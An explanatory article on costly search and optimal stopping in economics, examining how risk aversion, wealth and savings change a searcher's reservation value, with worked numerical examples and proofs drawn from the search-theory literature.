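# Risk aversion and costly exploration: how concave utility changes the value of search under uncertainty

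## What is a costly search problem, and what does it mean for the searcher to be risk averse?

In a costly search problem, someone must decide whether to settle on an option or keep looking. An unemployed worker can turn down a job and wait for the next offer, a car buyer can drive to one more dealer, and a firm can interview one more candidate. Each further look may turn up something better than the best option so far, but it has a search cost, which may be money, effort or delay. Search theory, a part of economics that overlaps with the mathematics of optimal stopping, studies when to keep searching and when to stop.

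The simplest version of the theory assumes that the searcher cares only about her average monetary result. Most people also dislike risk, and would take a sure sum over a gamble with a somewhat higher average. This dislike of risk could lead a searcher to search more or less. Another look resembles a gamble because it has a known cost and an uncertain gain. But it also provides information, and people often pay for information because they dislike risk.

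The model took shape between 1961 and 1979. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, observed that sellers of identical goods charge different prices. In February 1959, for example, Chicago dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for the same Chevrolet. Each additional seller a buyer visits lowers the best price she can expect, but by less than the one before, so she should keep searching until the cost of another visit equals the saving she expects from it. McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, applied the idea to unemployed workers who receive offers one at a time and must accept or reject each. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, then solved the case in which the options differ in cost and prospects. Neither McCall nor Weitzman modeled risk aversion. McCall remarks in a footnote that utility is probably nonlinear but does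 not pursue the point, and Weitzman lists risk aversion among the features missing from the model. The usual objective has not changed since. Beyhaghi and Cai's (2023) survey of later work, *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, still defines the searcher's utility as the prize she selects minus the total search cost.

### A searcher who does not mind risk

Suppose each offer is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100, independently of the others, and costs 2 to obtain. The searcher knows this from the start and may draw as many offers as she likes. She can also return to any earlier offer, which economists call recall. When she stops, she receives the best offer she has seen, minus 2 for every draw.

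Let z be the best offer so far and X the next draw. If X falls short of z, she still has z and is 2 poorer. If X exceeds z, she gains the difference. Her expected gain from one more draw, before paying for it, is therefore E[max(X − z, 0)], where E stands for the average over all possible draws. A draw beats z with probability (100 − z)/100, and when it does, it beats z by (100 − z)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives

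E[max(X − z, 0)] = (100 − z)²/200.

With 50 in hand, another draw promises a gain of 12.5, far more than it costs. With 70 in hand the figure is 4.5, and with 90 it is only 0.5. She is indifferent at the z that makes the expected gain equal to the search cost c:

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c, which here means (100 − z)²/200 = 2, so z = 80.

This z is her reservation value, called the reservation wage in job search. She draws again if she holds anything below 80 and stops if she holds anything above it.

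The equation considers only one more draw, although she could draw many more times. This is enough to determine the best choice for a risk-neutral searcher (one who ranks gambles by their expected monetary value). If her best offer so far is below 80, drawing once more and then stopping is already better than stopping now. If it is above 80, the next draw costs more than its expected gain, and so will every later draw, because recall keeps her best offer from falling.

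One offer in five exceeds 80, so she needs five draws on average. The offer she accepts averages 90 and her costs average 10, which leaves 80, the same as the reservation value. Weitzman observes that the reservation value equals the value of the whole search when there is an endless supply of identical options.

If a draw costs 0.5, the threshold rises to 90 and the search takes ten draws on average. If it costs 8, the threshold falls to 60 and the average falls to two and a half draws. Above a cost of 50, someone with nothing in hand should not search at all, which is how McCall explains discouraged workers who have left the labour market. Offers below the threshold matter only through their total probability. If every offer between 0 and 80 became 79, or became 0, her threshold would still be 80.

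A searcher also gains from being able to stop early. If she had to fix the number of draws in advance, roughly as in Stigler's analysis, she would do best with six and would net 73.7 on average, compared with 80 when she decides after each draw whether to continue. Knowing the distribution of offers helps too. McCall points out that overoptimistic workers stay unemployed too long. In the example, a searcher who wrongly believes that offers run from 10 to 110, and who never revises that belief, will hold out for 90. She expects to need five draws, but on average she needs ten and nets 75.

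Recall simplifies the argument here but doesn't benefit the searcher. Kohn and Shavell (1974), in *The Theory of Search*, note that with a known distribution and a constant search cost, the threshold never changes, so an offer that was once too low remains too low. Recall becomes useful when the threshold can fall, for instance because search costs rise or bad draws make the searcher more pessimistic about future offers.

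Even a searcher who follows the rule perfectly faces considerable risk. One search in five ends with the first draw, while about one in nine runs past ten draws and costs more than 20. A risk-neutral searcher is indifferent to this spread around the average net payoff of 80. Economists usually use concave utility to describe a searcher who dislikes it.

### Measuring risk aversion

Expected utility theory assigns a utility u(w) to each amount of wealth w and ranks gambles by their average utility. If u is a straight line, this ranking matches the ranking by expected money, and the person is risk neutral. If u is concave, meaning that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, the person is risk averse and prefers receiving a gamble's average payoff for certain to taking the gamble.

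The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount of money that she considers exactly as good as the gamble. For a single draw from the offers above, with no second chance and no other wealth, a risk-neutral person's certainty equivalent is the average offer, 50. It is 44.4 for someone whose utility is the square root of wealth and 36.8 for someone with logarithmic utility.

The logarithmic person looks more risk averse than the square-root person, and there are three ways of making that precise:

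- Her utility is a concave transformation of the other's. Here ln w = 2 ln √w, so her utility comes from bending the square root further.
- Her certainty equivalent is no higher, whatever the gamble.
- Her Arrow-Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion, −u''(w)/u'(w), is at least as high at every wealth level. For the logarithm it is 1/w, and for the square root 1/(2w).

The measure is named after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, and one of its sources is *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1992), a reprint of a 1964 article. The measure divides the curvature u'' by the slope u' because multiplying a utility function by ten multiplies u'' by ten without changing any choice among gambles.

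Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, proves that the three comparisons are equivalent. The step from concavity to certainty equivalents is short. Write a's utility as g(u_b), with g increasing and concave, and let c_a and c_b be the two people's certainty equivalents for a gamble X. The average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

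u_a(c_a) = E[g(u_b(X))] ≤ g(E[u_b(X)]) = g(u_b(c_b)) = u_a(c_b),

and hence c_a ≤ c_b.

This theorem has two limitations that matter for search. First, it does not rank every pair of people, since one utility function may be more curved than another at low wealth and less curved at high wealth. Second, a certainty equivalent compares a gamble with a sure thing, so "more risk averse" has a less clear meaning when both alternatives are gambles than when one is safe. Crawford, whose version of the theorem also covers how much people invest in a risky asset, warns that the equivalences can break down under plausible generalisations, for example when initial wealth is itself uncertain.

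Risk aversion can also change as a person grows richer, and economists describe how with a few families of utility functions. Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) means exponential utility, u(w) = −e^(−αw), whose Arrow-Pratt measure is α at every wealth level. Under CARA, a normally distributed gamble with mean μ and variance σ² has the certainty equivalent μ − ½ασ², as set out in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. With α = 0.01, a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, the certainty equivalent is 48 at any level of wealth. Decreasing absolute risk aversion (DARA), which the same notes call more plausible, means that a richer person minds a given gamble less. Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), the family of power and logarithmic functions, is a special case of DARA in which −w·u''(w)/u'(w) stays fixed, so attitudes to a gamble over a given fraction of wealth do not change with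 wealth. A person with logarithmic utility would give up 13.4% of her wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing half of it, whether she owns 100 or 10,000.

The table gives the certainty equivalent of a coin flip for 100 or nothing, on top of existing wealth.

| Utility | Family | At wealth 100 | At wealth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Risk neutral | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Exponential, α = 0.01 | CARA | 38.0 | 38.0 |
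| Square root | CRRA, and so DARA | 45.7 | 49.4 |
| Logarithm | CRRA, and so DARA | 41.4 | 48.8 |

### What the utility is a utility of

To define a risk-averse searcher, a model must also specify what the concave utility function u applies to, and there are three common choices. The choice makes no difference with linear utility and no discounting, but it can matter a great deal with concave utility.

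When utility depends on **final wealth after costs**, the searcher maximises the average of u(wealth + prize − total cost). This suits a search whose costs are monetary and which ends in a single settlement, such as selling a house. Past spending now matters because it reduces her wealth, whereas it did not appear in the risk-neutral equation. The same cost can also lower her utility more when she has less. For example, a searcher with square-root utility and no other wealth has made five draws at 2 each, and a sixth finds nothing better. If her best offer is 90, the sixth draw reduces her final wealth from 80 to 78 and lowers her utility by 0.11. If her best offer is 20, it reduces her final wealth from 10 to 8 and lowers her utility by 0.33.

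**Each period's payoff.** Here she adds up utility over time, usually with a discount factor β that shrinks later periods. The basic equation appears, with linear utility, in Border, in *Notes on Simple Job Search Models*. With a general u, and with b for the income she receives while searching, an offer of wage w is worth

V(w) = max{u(w)/(1 − β), u(b) + β·E[V(X)]}.

Accepting yields u(w) in every period from now on, while rejecting yields u(b) now and a new offer next period. This form suits an unemployed worker who lives on each month's income. The same function u then describes both her dislike of gambles and her dislike of income that varies over time.

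**Utility may apply to the prize alone.** The searcher then maximises the average of u(prize) minus a cost measured in units of utility. In Kohn and Shavell's "inspection" case, she looks at each item without using it, loses some utility with every look, and then enjoys the best item permanently. (In their "experience" case, she consumes each sample for one period, as with restaurant meals, and a bad meal is itself the cost.) This form suits costs such as tedium or effort, which do not depend on how rich she is. Multiplying u by ten does not change her attitude to gambles, but if the cost stays at, say, 0.1 units of utility, it becomes ten times smaller relative to the utility of the prize. Any comparison between two people in this form therefore has to specify how the cost is set for each of them.

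### Kinds of exploration, and what "explores more" means

In the uniform example, the searcher draws from a known distribution. She can accept each draw, she learns nothing from it about the next one, and her payoff is certain once she stops.

Buying a signal before a decision differs from searching for a prize, because the signal only provides information. Suppose a machine priced at 45 is equally likely to be sound and worth 100 or faulty and worth nothing. A risk-neutral buyer who buys it without an inspection gains 5 on average. If an inspection reveals its condition, she buys only when it is sound and gains 27.5 on average before paying for the inspection, so she would pay up to 22.5 for it. Buying without an inspection is a gamble, with even odds of gaining 55 or losing 45.

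A person can also explore by trying an unknown option. In a bandit problem, for example, she chooses repeatedly among options and learns how good each one is only by using it. Each trial gives her both a payoff and information, and its cost is the payoff a familiar option would have given her.

Real cases often mix these kinds. A worker who is unsure what employers pay learns about future offers from each one she receives, so a single cutoff may not describe when she stops. Kohn and Shavell describe a searcher who knows that either every draw is 1, or draws are almost always 3 and very rarely 2. If the search cost is low, she stops after a first draw of 1, because nothing better exists. She continues after a 2, because a 3 is almost certain to follow, and she stops after a 3.

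Comparing two decision-makers requires a definition of more exploration that works for all of these cases. One person explores more than another if she continues in every situation where the other would, and also in some where the other would stop. Kohn and Shavell use the same idea when they compare the sets of offers at which two searchers would stop. They cannot compare thresholds in units of utility, because those units differ from person to person. In the uniform example, someone who holds out for 85 explores more than someone who holds out for 80. Given the same sequence of offers, she never stops first, and she makes 6.7 draws on average instead of 5.

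The definition is strict and leaves some pairs of searchers unranked. Suppose one searcher holds out for 90 at first but for only 60 after five draws, while another always holds out for 80. With 85 in hand after two draws, the first continues and the second stops. With 70 in hand after six draws, the first stops and the second continues. By this definition, neither explores more than the other, even if one makes more draws on average.

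## Why does a risk-averse searcher usually stop sooner?

Suppose a searcher in the uniform example already holds an offer of 80, which is a risk-neutral searcher's reservation value. If she pays 2 for one more draw and then stops, she has a four in five chance of failing to beat 80 and ending up with 78, and a one in five chance of ending up with something between 78 and 98. This gamble averages 80, so a risk-neutral searcher is indifferent to it. A risk-averse searcher turns it down because she can have 80 for certain by stopping. Planning several more draws would not help her, since no such plan averages more than 80 either. She therefore stops at 80, and she would also stop at offers a little below it.

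A risk-averse searcher has a lower reservation value than a risk-neutral one because stopping leaves her with a known prize, while continuing means paying a certain cost for an uncertain gain. This argument covers only that comparison, and it assumes that she pays in money and cares about her final wealth. Kohn and Shavell proved a broader result in Theorem 16 of their article, which ranks any two searchers when one is more risk averse than the other.

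### A proof for any two searchers

In their model the searcher makes at most one draw per period. She discounts the future at a rate r, so a unit of utility received i periods from now is worth 1/(1 + r)^i units today. Each period of search gives her some utility, which is negative if searching is unpleasant or expensive. Once she stops, she keeps the best option she has found and enjoys it in every later period. A utility of y per period forever is worth y/r.

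Person A has the utility function u. Person B has g(u), where g is increasing and strictly concave, so B is the more risk averse of the two. They discount at the same rate and hold the same beliefs about future draws. Let s_A and s_B be their thresholds, each in that person's own units of utility. The theorem is

s_B < g(s_A).

The right-hand side is the utility B would get from an option exactly at A's threshold. B's threshold is lower, so B strictly prefers to stop with an option that leaves A indifferent. B therefore accepts every option that A accepts, and some that A rejects. By the definition given earlier, A explores more.

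The proof starts from an option at B's threshold. Let s be the utility this option gives A, so that g(s) = s_B. If A would keep searching with this option in hand, then s is below s_A and the theorem follows.

B is indifferent between stopping here and following the best plan that involves at least one more draw. Under that plan B makes n further draws, where n depends on luck. Let k_i be the payoff A would receive in the i-th period of search, and let m be the utility A would get from the best option in hand at the end. With recall, m is never below s. B would receive g(k_i) and g(m) in the same circumstances, whereas stopping now would give B g(s) in every period. Because B is indifferent, the differences between the plan and stopping average to zero:

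0 = E[(g(k_1) − g(s))/(1 + r) + … + (g(k_n) − g(s))/(1 + r)^n + (g(m) − g(s))/(r(1 + r)^n)].

A concave function never rises above its tangent. Hence g(x) − g(s) ≤ g'(s)(x − s) for every x, and the inequality is strict unless x equals s. Replacing each difference in the equation by the corresponding tangent value makes the total larger:

0 < g'(s)·E[(k_1 − s)/(1 + r) + … + (k_n − s)/(1 + r)^n + (m − s)/(r(1 + r)^n)].

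The expectation is now what A would gain by following B's plan instead of stopping. Since g'(s) is positive, that gain is positive too. A's own best plan is at least as good as B's, so A continues at s. Hence s < s_A, and applying g to both sides gives s_B < g(s_A).

The tangent step shows why A and B differ. Compared with a straight line through s, the concave function g makes losses below s larger and gains above s smaller. A searcher accepts payoffs below s during the search in the hope of a payoff above s afterwards, so both effects make continuing less attractive.

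Some numbers make this concrete. Let each offer be a wage per period, uniform between 0 and 100, and let the worker receive 40 per period while she searches. The discount rate is 5% per period. If A has linear utility, A's threshold solves

s − 40 = E[max(X − s, 0)]/0.05.

The left side is the income A gives up for one period by turning down s. The right side is the expected improvement in the wage, valued as a permanent income. Both sides equal 40 at s = 80. If B's utility is the square root of income, the corresponding equation is

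√s − √40 = E[max(√X − √s, 0)]/0.05,

which gives a wage of 78.4. For someone with logarithmic utility the threshold is 76.6. The expected number of draws falls from 5 for the linear searcher to 4.6 and 4.3 for the other two. At B's threshold, living on 40 for a period costs B 17% more than the tangent line would imply, and an improvement to 100 is worth 6% less.

The theorem's proof doesn't require the draws to be independent or the searcher to know their distribution, so the theorem also covers people who learn as they search. Kohn and Shavell add that their results still hold, with only trivial changes to the proofs, if the searcher cannot return to earlier options, has a limited number of draws, or enjoys the prize for only a limited time.

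Part of the effect in this model has nothing to do with risk. Suppose the worker holds an offer of 80 and knows for certain that the next one will be 82. Waiting costs her 40 of income for one period and raises her income by 2 in every later period, which at 5% is worth exactly 40. The linear searcher is therefore indifferent, but the square-root searcher takes the 80 because she dislikes a period of low income even when she knows it will end. QuantEcon's lecture *Job Search V* makes the same point, noting that adding a concave utility of each period's income does not isolate the preference for a sure offer over an uncertain one. Applying utility only to final wealth avoids this problem.

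### Why the search cost must be transformed too

In the proof, g applies to the payoffs during the search as well as to the prize. If utility applies only to the prize and the search cost stays fixed in units of utility, comparisons between people become unreliable.

Return to the original example, with a single prize uniform between 0 and 100, and let each draw cost 2 units of utility. The searcher is indifferent at the z that satisfies

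E[max(u(X) − u(z), 0)] = 2.

For u(x) = b√x, where b is any positive number, the equation becomes

b(10 − √z)²(20 + √z)/300 = 2.

The threshold is 73.1 with b = 10, 80.7 with b = 20, and 91.2 with b = 100. All three utility functions rank gambles over prizes identically. Yet someone who compared the first threshold with the risk-neutral threshold of 80 would conclude that risk aversion reduces search, while someone who used either of the others would conclude that it increases search.

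The thresholds differ because 2 units of utility are equivalent to different sums of money in each case. Under 10√x, an extra unit of money adds about 0.58 units of utility near the threshold, so each draw costs the equivalent of about 3.4 in money. Under 20√x, it adds about 1.11, so each draw costs about 1.8. A risk-neutral searcher would set a threshold of 73.9 if each draw cost 3.4, and 81.0 if each cost 1.8. At the same monetary cost, the risk-averse searcher's threshold is lower in both comparisons, but by less than one point. Nearly all of the gap between 73.1 and 80.7 therefore comes from the change in monetary cost.

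This problem rarely arises in standard search theory. In their handbook survey *Search*, McMillan and Rothschild (1994) measure the prize and the search cost in the same units. They remark that it makes little practical difference whether those units are money or utility, because most search theory assumes constant marginal utility. The choice does matter when utility is concave.

Kohn and Shavell also measure search costs in units of utility, but they transform the costs along with the prizes, which avoids the problem. If g merely doubles A's utility, it also doubles the payoff during the search, so both sides of B's indifference condition double and the threshold does not change. In the wage example, the threshold is 78.4 whether the worker's utility is √x or 20√x, because the same function applies to her wage and to the 40 she receives while searching.

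This solution fits income and other monetary costs naturally. For effort it is more of a convention, because a person's dislike of gambles over money does not determine how much she minds another afternoon of interviews. One way to compare two people who search by spending effort is to ask how much money each would pay to avoid one more draw. If the amounts differ, their thresholds can differ for a reason unrelated to risk aversion.

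### How much lower the threshold is when costs are in money

When the searcher pays in money and cares only about final wealth, the prize and the cost are already in the same units. The simplest case is CARA, with u(w) = −e^(−aw), where a is her absolute risk aversion. Suppose she has z in hand and has already spent t. Stopping gives her a utility of −e^(−a(z − t)). Drawing once more and then stopping gives her, on average, −E[e^(−a(max(X, z) − c − t))]. Past spending multiplies both expressions by e^(at), so it has no effect on her choice. Setting the two equal gives

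e^(ac)·E[e^(−a·max(X, z))] = e^(−az).

The earlier argument for looking only one draw ahead still holds, because what she has already spent does not affect her attitude to the next draw.

Bäuerle and Rieder (2017), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time*, obtain the same condition for a homeowner who receives offers one at a time and pays for upkeep until she sells. With a known distribution of offers, it reads

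z = −c − (1/a)·ln E[e^(−a·max(X, z))].

The right-hand side is the certainty equivalent of continuing. A CARA searcher's reservation value is therefore the sure amount she considers as good as the whole search, just as a risk-neutral searcher's is the search's average payoff.

For offers uniform between 0 and 100, multiplying the indifference condition by e^(az − ac) and working out the average gives

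z/100 + (1 − e^(−a(100 − z)))/(100a) = e^(−ac).

The first term comes from draws that fail to beat z, and the second from draws that succeed. When a is very small, the equation reduces to the risk-neutral one. The table gives numerical solutions to the equation in a for a search cost of 2. The second column shows how risk-averse each searcher is, measured by the certainty equivalent of a coin flip for 100 or nothing.

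| Absolute risk aversion a | Coin flip for 100 or nothing | Reservation value | Expected draws | Average net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | 50.0 | 80.0 | 5.0 | 80.0 |
| 0.01 | 38.0 | 79.4 | 4.9 | 80.0 |
| 0.05 | 13.7 | 76.7 | 4.3 | 79.8 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 72.5 | 3.6 | 79.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 34.8 | 1.5 | 64.3 |

The effect is small unless the searcher is very risk averse. Someone who would sell the coin flip for 38 holds out for 79.4 and searches almost exactly as long as a risk-neutral person. Even at a = 0.05, where the searcher would sell the coin flip for less than 14, the threshold falls by only 3.3 and the search shortens by less than one draw on average. Risk aversion matters less here than in the coin flip because a searcher who already holds an offer near 80 can lose only 2 on the next draw and gain at most about 20, while the coin flip puts 100 at stake.

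At a = 0.5 the threshold falls sharply because of the small chance of a very long search. If this searcher held out for 80, each draw would fail with probability 0.8, and each extra payment of 2 would multiply her disutility by e^(0.5 × 2), or about 2.7. Since 0.8 × 2.7 is greater than 1, the disutility would grow faster than the probability of needing many draws shrinks, and her expected utility would be minus infinity. The same is true of any threshold of 36.8 or more. Her best threshold is 34.8, just below that limit.

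This extreme result depends on her costs, and therefore her possible debts, being able to grow without limit. Limiting the number of draws would make her expected utility finite. An a of 0.5 also implies far more risk aversion than people ordinarily show at these stakes, since she would accept 1.4 instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing.

A lower threshold can make the searcher's final payoff more variable. The standard deviation of her net payoff is 10.6 with a threshold of 80, but 18.9 with a threshold of 34.8, because she then accepts any prize from 34.8 to 100. She tolerates more variation in the prize because she rarely has to pay for a long run of failures, the outcome that CARA utility penalises most heavily.

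### Stopping problems in general

The same conclusion holds for concave utility functions other than the exponential, and for stopping problems without a series of job offers or bids. Bäuerle and Rieder consider a person who watches a process, pays or receives an amount in each period, and collects a final reward when she stops, with utility applied to the total. They prove that the more risk-averse of two people never stops later. The final reward can depend on the current state of the process, so the result covers problems in which an opportunity disappears if the person passes it up.

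Their proof works backwards from a deadline. Suppose one person has utility W and the other, more risk averse, has U = h(W), with h increasing and concave. At the deadline both must take what they have, and the second person's utility is exactly h of the first person's. One period earlier, the same is true if they stop. If they continue, they face a gamble, and by Jensen's inequality

E[h(W)] ≤ h(E[W]).

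Continuing is therefore worth at most h(v) to the second person, where v is its value to the first. So if the first person prefers to stop, the second does too. Repeating this step gives the result for every earlier period. Bäuerle and Rieder extend it to problems without a deadline, if the final reward is bounded and waiting always costs at least some fixed amount.

The paper's introduction and conclusion state the result backwards. In both, the more risk-averse person stops later, but in the theorem, its proof and the numerical example, she stops sooner or at the same time.

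The proof treats stopping differently from continuing only because stopping gives a sure amount. The value of stopping to the second person is therefore exactly h applied to its value to the first, while Jensen's inequality applies to the value of continuing. If stopping also left both people with a gamble, as it does for someone who buys a machine without inspecting it, the inequality would apply to both choices, and greater risk aversion could make either one relatively more attractive.

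Nachman (1972) addressed the general question in *On Risk Aversion and Optimal Stopping*, a Northwestern University discussion paper, two years before Kohn and Shavell's article appeared. Hall, Lippman and McCall (1979), in *Expected utility maximizing job search*, then applied expected utility to the problem that McCall had first solved for a risk-neutral worker. McMillan and Rothschild list this chapter among the few exceptions to the usual assumption of constant marginal utility.

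Much of the later work uses exponential utility. Popp (2016), in *Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, places the chapter by Hall and colleagues in this line of research and finds much less work on general utility functions. Exponential utility is easier to work with because past costs cancel in the CARA equation. With most other utility functions, the searcher has to keep track of what she has spent.

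In *Expected utility maximization of optimal stopping problems*, Müller (2000) showed that a threshold rule remains optimal for every utility function when offers are independent, each observation costs money and the searcher cannot return to earlier offers. In *Direct Tests of the Reservation Wage Property*, Cox and Oaxaca (1992) use a model of job search with a deadline in which a risk-averse worker's reservation wage never exceeds a risk-neutral worker's.

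However, the searcher's reservation value can change during the search even when the distribution of offers is known and there is no deadline. Each payment leaves her poorer, which under DARA makes her more averse to the next gamble, and Bäuerle and Rieder show that her reservation value then never rises. Without DARA, it can rise. A risk-neutral searcher often becomes less selective as a deadline approaches, but Müller found examples of risk-averse searchers who become more selective.

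## How do wealth, savings and insurance change the willingness to keep searching?

A CARA searcher's reservation value does not depend on her wealth, which cancels from her decision just as past spending does. Under DARA, wealth does not cancel, so the same person at two levels of wealth behaves like two searchers with different utility functions. With 10 in the bank she values a prize x at u(10 + x), and with 1,000 she values it at u(1,000 + x). DARA makes the first function more curved than the second at every x, so the first is a concave transformation of the second. Bäuerle and Rieder's comparison of two searchers then implies that she never stops later with 10 in the bank than with 1,000.

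A searcher in the uniform example with CRRA utility and a coefficient of 3 has u(w) = −1/(2w²). She is quite risk averse. At wealth 100, she would accept as little as 26.5 in place of a coin flip that pays 100 or nothing. With a search cost of 2, her reservation value is about 78.0 if her wealth apart from the offers is 10, 79.0 if it is 100 and 79.8 if it is 1,000. A risk-neutral searcher's reservation value is 80.

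Paying for draws lowers her threshold in the same way. If she starts with 10 and spends all of it on five draws, her threshold falls from 78.0 to 77.7. She would now accept an offer of 77.8 that she rejected at the start, so recall has some value even though she knows the distribution and the search cost never changes. The fall is small because five draws cost little compared with the prize. Wealth can matter more to someone who has to live on her savings while she searches.

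### Searching while living on savings

Danforth (1974), in *Expected Utility, Infinite Horizon and Job Search*, studied an unemployed worker who decides each period how much to spend and whether to take a job. She receives benefits, pays search costs, and can save or borrow at a fixed interest rate. An accepted job lasts forever, and she cannot return to an offer she has rejected. She maximises the discounted sum of her utility from consumption, and her utility function has decreasing absolute risk aversion (DARA).

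A risk-averse worker must choose her job search strategy and her spending together, because how long she can comfortably wait depends on her savings, and how much she should save depends on how long she expects to wait. A worker who maximises expected income can choose her search strategy first and then plan her spending, and her savings do not affect which jobs she accepts.

Danforth proves that the lowest income a worker will accept rises with her savings. Taking a job gives her a known lifetime income, while waiting is a gamble. Suppose that waiting is equally likely to lead to lifetime earnings of 100 or 40, and that her utility is the logarithm of savings plus earnings. She will accept any job worth more than the certainty equivalent of that gamble, which is 63.2 if she has no savings, 64.9 if she has 20, 67.3 if she has 100 and 69.2 if she has 500. A risk-neutral worker would hold out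 for 70 at any level of savings.

Danforth also shows that the worker runs her savings down while she is unemployed. The proof assumes she is impatient enough that her discount factor multiplied by one plus the interest rate is less than 1, so the return on saving is too low to make her postpone spending. Together, the two results imply that her reservation wage falls the longer she is unemployed, stopping only if she reaches her borrowing limit. This happens even though offers come from the same distribution every period, she learns nothing from them, and she faces no deadline.

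Other economists had already explained falling reservation wages in two ways. In some models the worker faced a deadline, such as retirement, and in others she at first overestimated the demand for her work and gradually corrected the mistake. Danforth found it unappealing to assume that workers were so consistently naive. The deadline models would imply that reservation wages fall faster among workers closer to retirement, and a study by Kasper had found evidence against this. Danforth returned to the subject in *On the Role of Consumption and Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (1977), a working paper with the same title as the 1979 book chapter that later economists usually cite.

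### Why an unemployed worker values savings more

Rendon (2025), in *Prudent Job Search and Consumption Sensitivity*, gives a new proof of the wealth effect that shows more clearly where it comes from. The model has two value functions, one for a worker with a permanent job at wage w and one for an unemployed worker with benefits b. In both, A is her current wealth, A' is what she carries into the next period, r is the interest rate and β is her discount factor:

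V_e(A, w) = max over A' of {U(A + w − A'/(1 + r)) + β·V_e(A', w)}

V_u(A) = max over A' of {U(A + b − A'/(1 + r)) + β·EV_u(A')}.

The last term, EV_u, is the expected value of starting the next period unemployed. With probability λ the worker receives an offer X and takes the better of V_e(A', X) and V_u(A'). Otherwise she stays unemployed, with value V_u(A').

At her reservation wage w*, she is indifferent between employment and unemployment, so V_e(A, w*) = V_u(A). Rendon calls this wage a risk premium, but in the terms used so far it is closer to a certainty equivalent, because it is the permanent wage that is just as good as continuing an uncertain search.

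Differentiating the indifference condition with respect to wealth gives the slope of the reservation wage:

dw*/dA = (∂V_u/∂A − ∂V_e/∂A) / (∂V_e/∂w), evaluated at w*.

The denominator is positive because a higher wage is always better. The reservation wage therefore rises with wealth exactly when an extra unit of savings is worth more to her while unemployed than in a job at that wage. She is indifferent between the two states, but extra savings can still be worth more in one than in the other.

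DARA settles which is larger. Write marginal utility with a minus sign as a function of utility itself, −u' = k(u). The slope of k is −u''/u', the measure of absolute risk aversion. Under DARA this slope falls as utility rises, so k is concave. If a gamble G is exactly as good as a sure amount s, Jensen's inequality gives

−E[u'(G)] = E[k(u(G))] < k(E[u(G)]) = k(u(s)) = −u'(s),

and hence E[u'(G)] > u'(s). In the example with log utility and no savings, the gamble between 100 and 40 is as good as a sure 63.2. Marginal utility averages 0.0175 under the gamble and is 0.0158 with the sure amount, so an extra unit of savings is worth about 11% more to the worker who waits. Rendon's proof carries this comparison through the saving decision and from one period to the next.

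The theorem also shows that, at her reservation wage, the worker would spend more in the job than she does while unemployed. Her spending would be the same in both states at a lower wage, which Rendon calls the consumption reservation wage. She turns down a wage between the two, even though it would let her spend more immediately, because waiting is worth more overall.

With CRRA utility, the reservation wage approaches the risk-neutral one as wealth grows without limit, because a very rich worker can afford a long period without work. Near the borrowing limit, small changes in wealth have a very large effect on the reservation wage. Additional savings should therefore matter most for people who have almost none.

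Rendon says that Danforth's 1979 chapter has no formal proof of the wealth effect and relies on an analogy with Danforth's earlier work on lotteries. The 1974 paper contains a proof but takes the central step from a companion paper about workers with a finite career.

### When a risk-averse searcher welcomes a gamble

The same difference in the value of savings can make a risk-averse worker want to gamble. Suppose she has log utility and holds an offer worth 65 over her lifetime, while waiting again leads to 100 or 40 with equal odds. With savings of 22.5 she is indifferent, since √(122.5 × 62.5) = 87.5 = 22.5 + 65. She accepts the offer if her savings are lower and waits if they are higher.

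Suppose someone offers her a fair coin flip for 2 before she has to answer the employer. If she loses, she has 20.5 and takes the job. If she wins, she has 24.5 and waits. The flip raises her average utility by as much as an extra 0.03 in cash would. She benefits because she can decide after seeing the result, and an extra unit of savings is worth more to her if she waits than if she takes the job. A flip for 10 would make her worse off because her risk aversion would outweigh this advantage.

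Her utility as a function of savings follows one concave curve if she accepts and another if she waits, and she always chooses the higher one. The curves cross at savings of 22.5, where the waiting curve is steeper, so the combined curve bends upwards there. Her utility over savings is therefore convex around the crossing, even though her utility over consumption is concave everywhere.

In the full job-search model, an unemployed worker decides how much to save before she knows her next offer. Averaging over the possible offers smooths out the kink and may remove the convex stretch altogether. Rendon shows that her value function, averaged over the next offer, is concave if the curvature of the unemployed worker's value function is at least as large as a certain ratio. That ratio is the rate at which extra savings reduce her chance of taking a job next period, divided by her chance of staying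 unemployed. Under CARA, savings do not affect her choice of job, so the convex stretch cannot arise.

Economists have dealt with the convexity in different ways. Danforth accepted it and wrote, in a passage Rendon quotes, that the unemployed person "will be a risk preferrer for some levels of wealth holdings." Others let workers use lotteries over wealth to smooth out the convex stretches, or argued that the problem disappears at realistic parameter values. Rendon's later results assume concavity. The convexity leaves the wealth effect intact, but it makes a job seeker's willingness to take side bets an unreliable guide to her basic attitude to risk.

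### When the job is the gamble

In Danforth's model, a worker who accepts a job keeps it forever, so accepting ends all uncertainty. In Rendon's more realistic model, an employed worker may be laid off, receive an outside offer or quit, so neither accepting nor rejecting an offer is safe. The effect of wealth then depends on whether offers arrive faster for unemployed or employed workers.

- If offers arrive faster during unemployment, taking a job means giving up some chances of a better one. The reservation wage is above the benefit level and rises with wealth, as in Danforth's model.
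- If they arrive at the same rate, a job that pays exactly the benefit level is no different from being unemployed. The reservation wage equals the benefit, whatever the worker's wealth.
- If they arrive faster in work, a job is valuable partly because it leads to other jobs. The worker accepts less than her benefits to get one, and her reservation wage falls as her wealth rises.

The reversal in the last case also comes from DARA. Suppose staying unemployed is worth a certain 60 over a lifetime, and an entry-level job is equally likely to lead to 100 or 40. A worker with log utility and no savings would give up at most 2.9 to get the entry-level job. With savings of 100 she would give up to 7.2, and a risk-neutral worker would give up to 10. Wealth again makes the worker more willing to gamble, but here she has to stop searching from unemployment to take the gamble, so she becomes less choosy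 about her first job.

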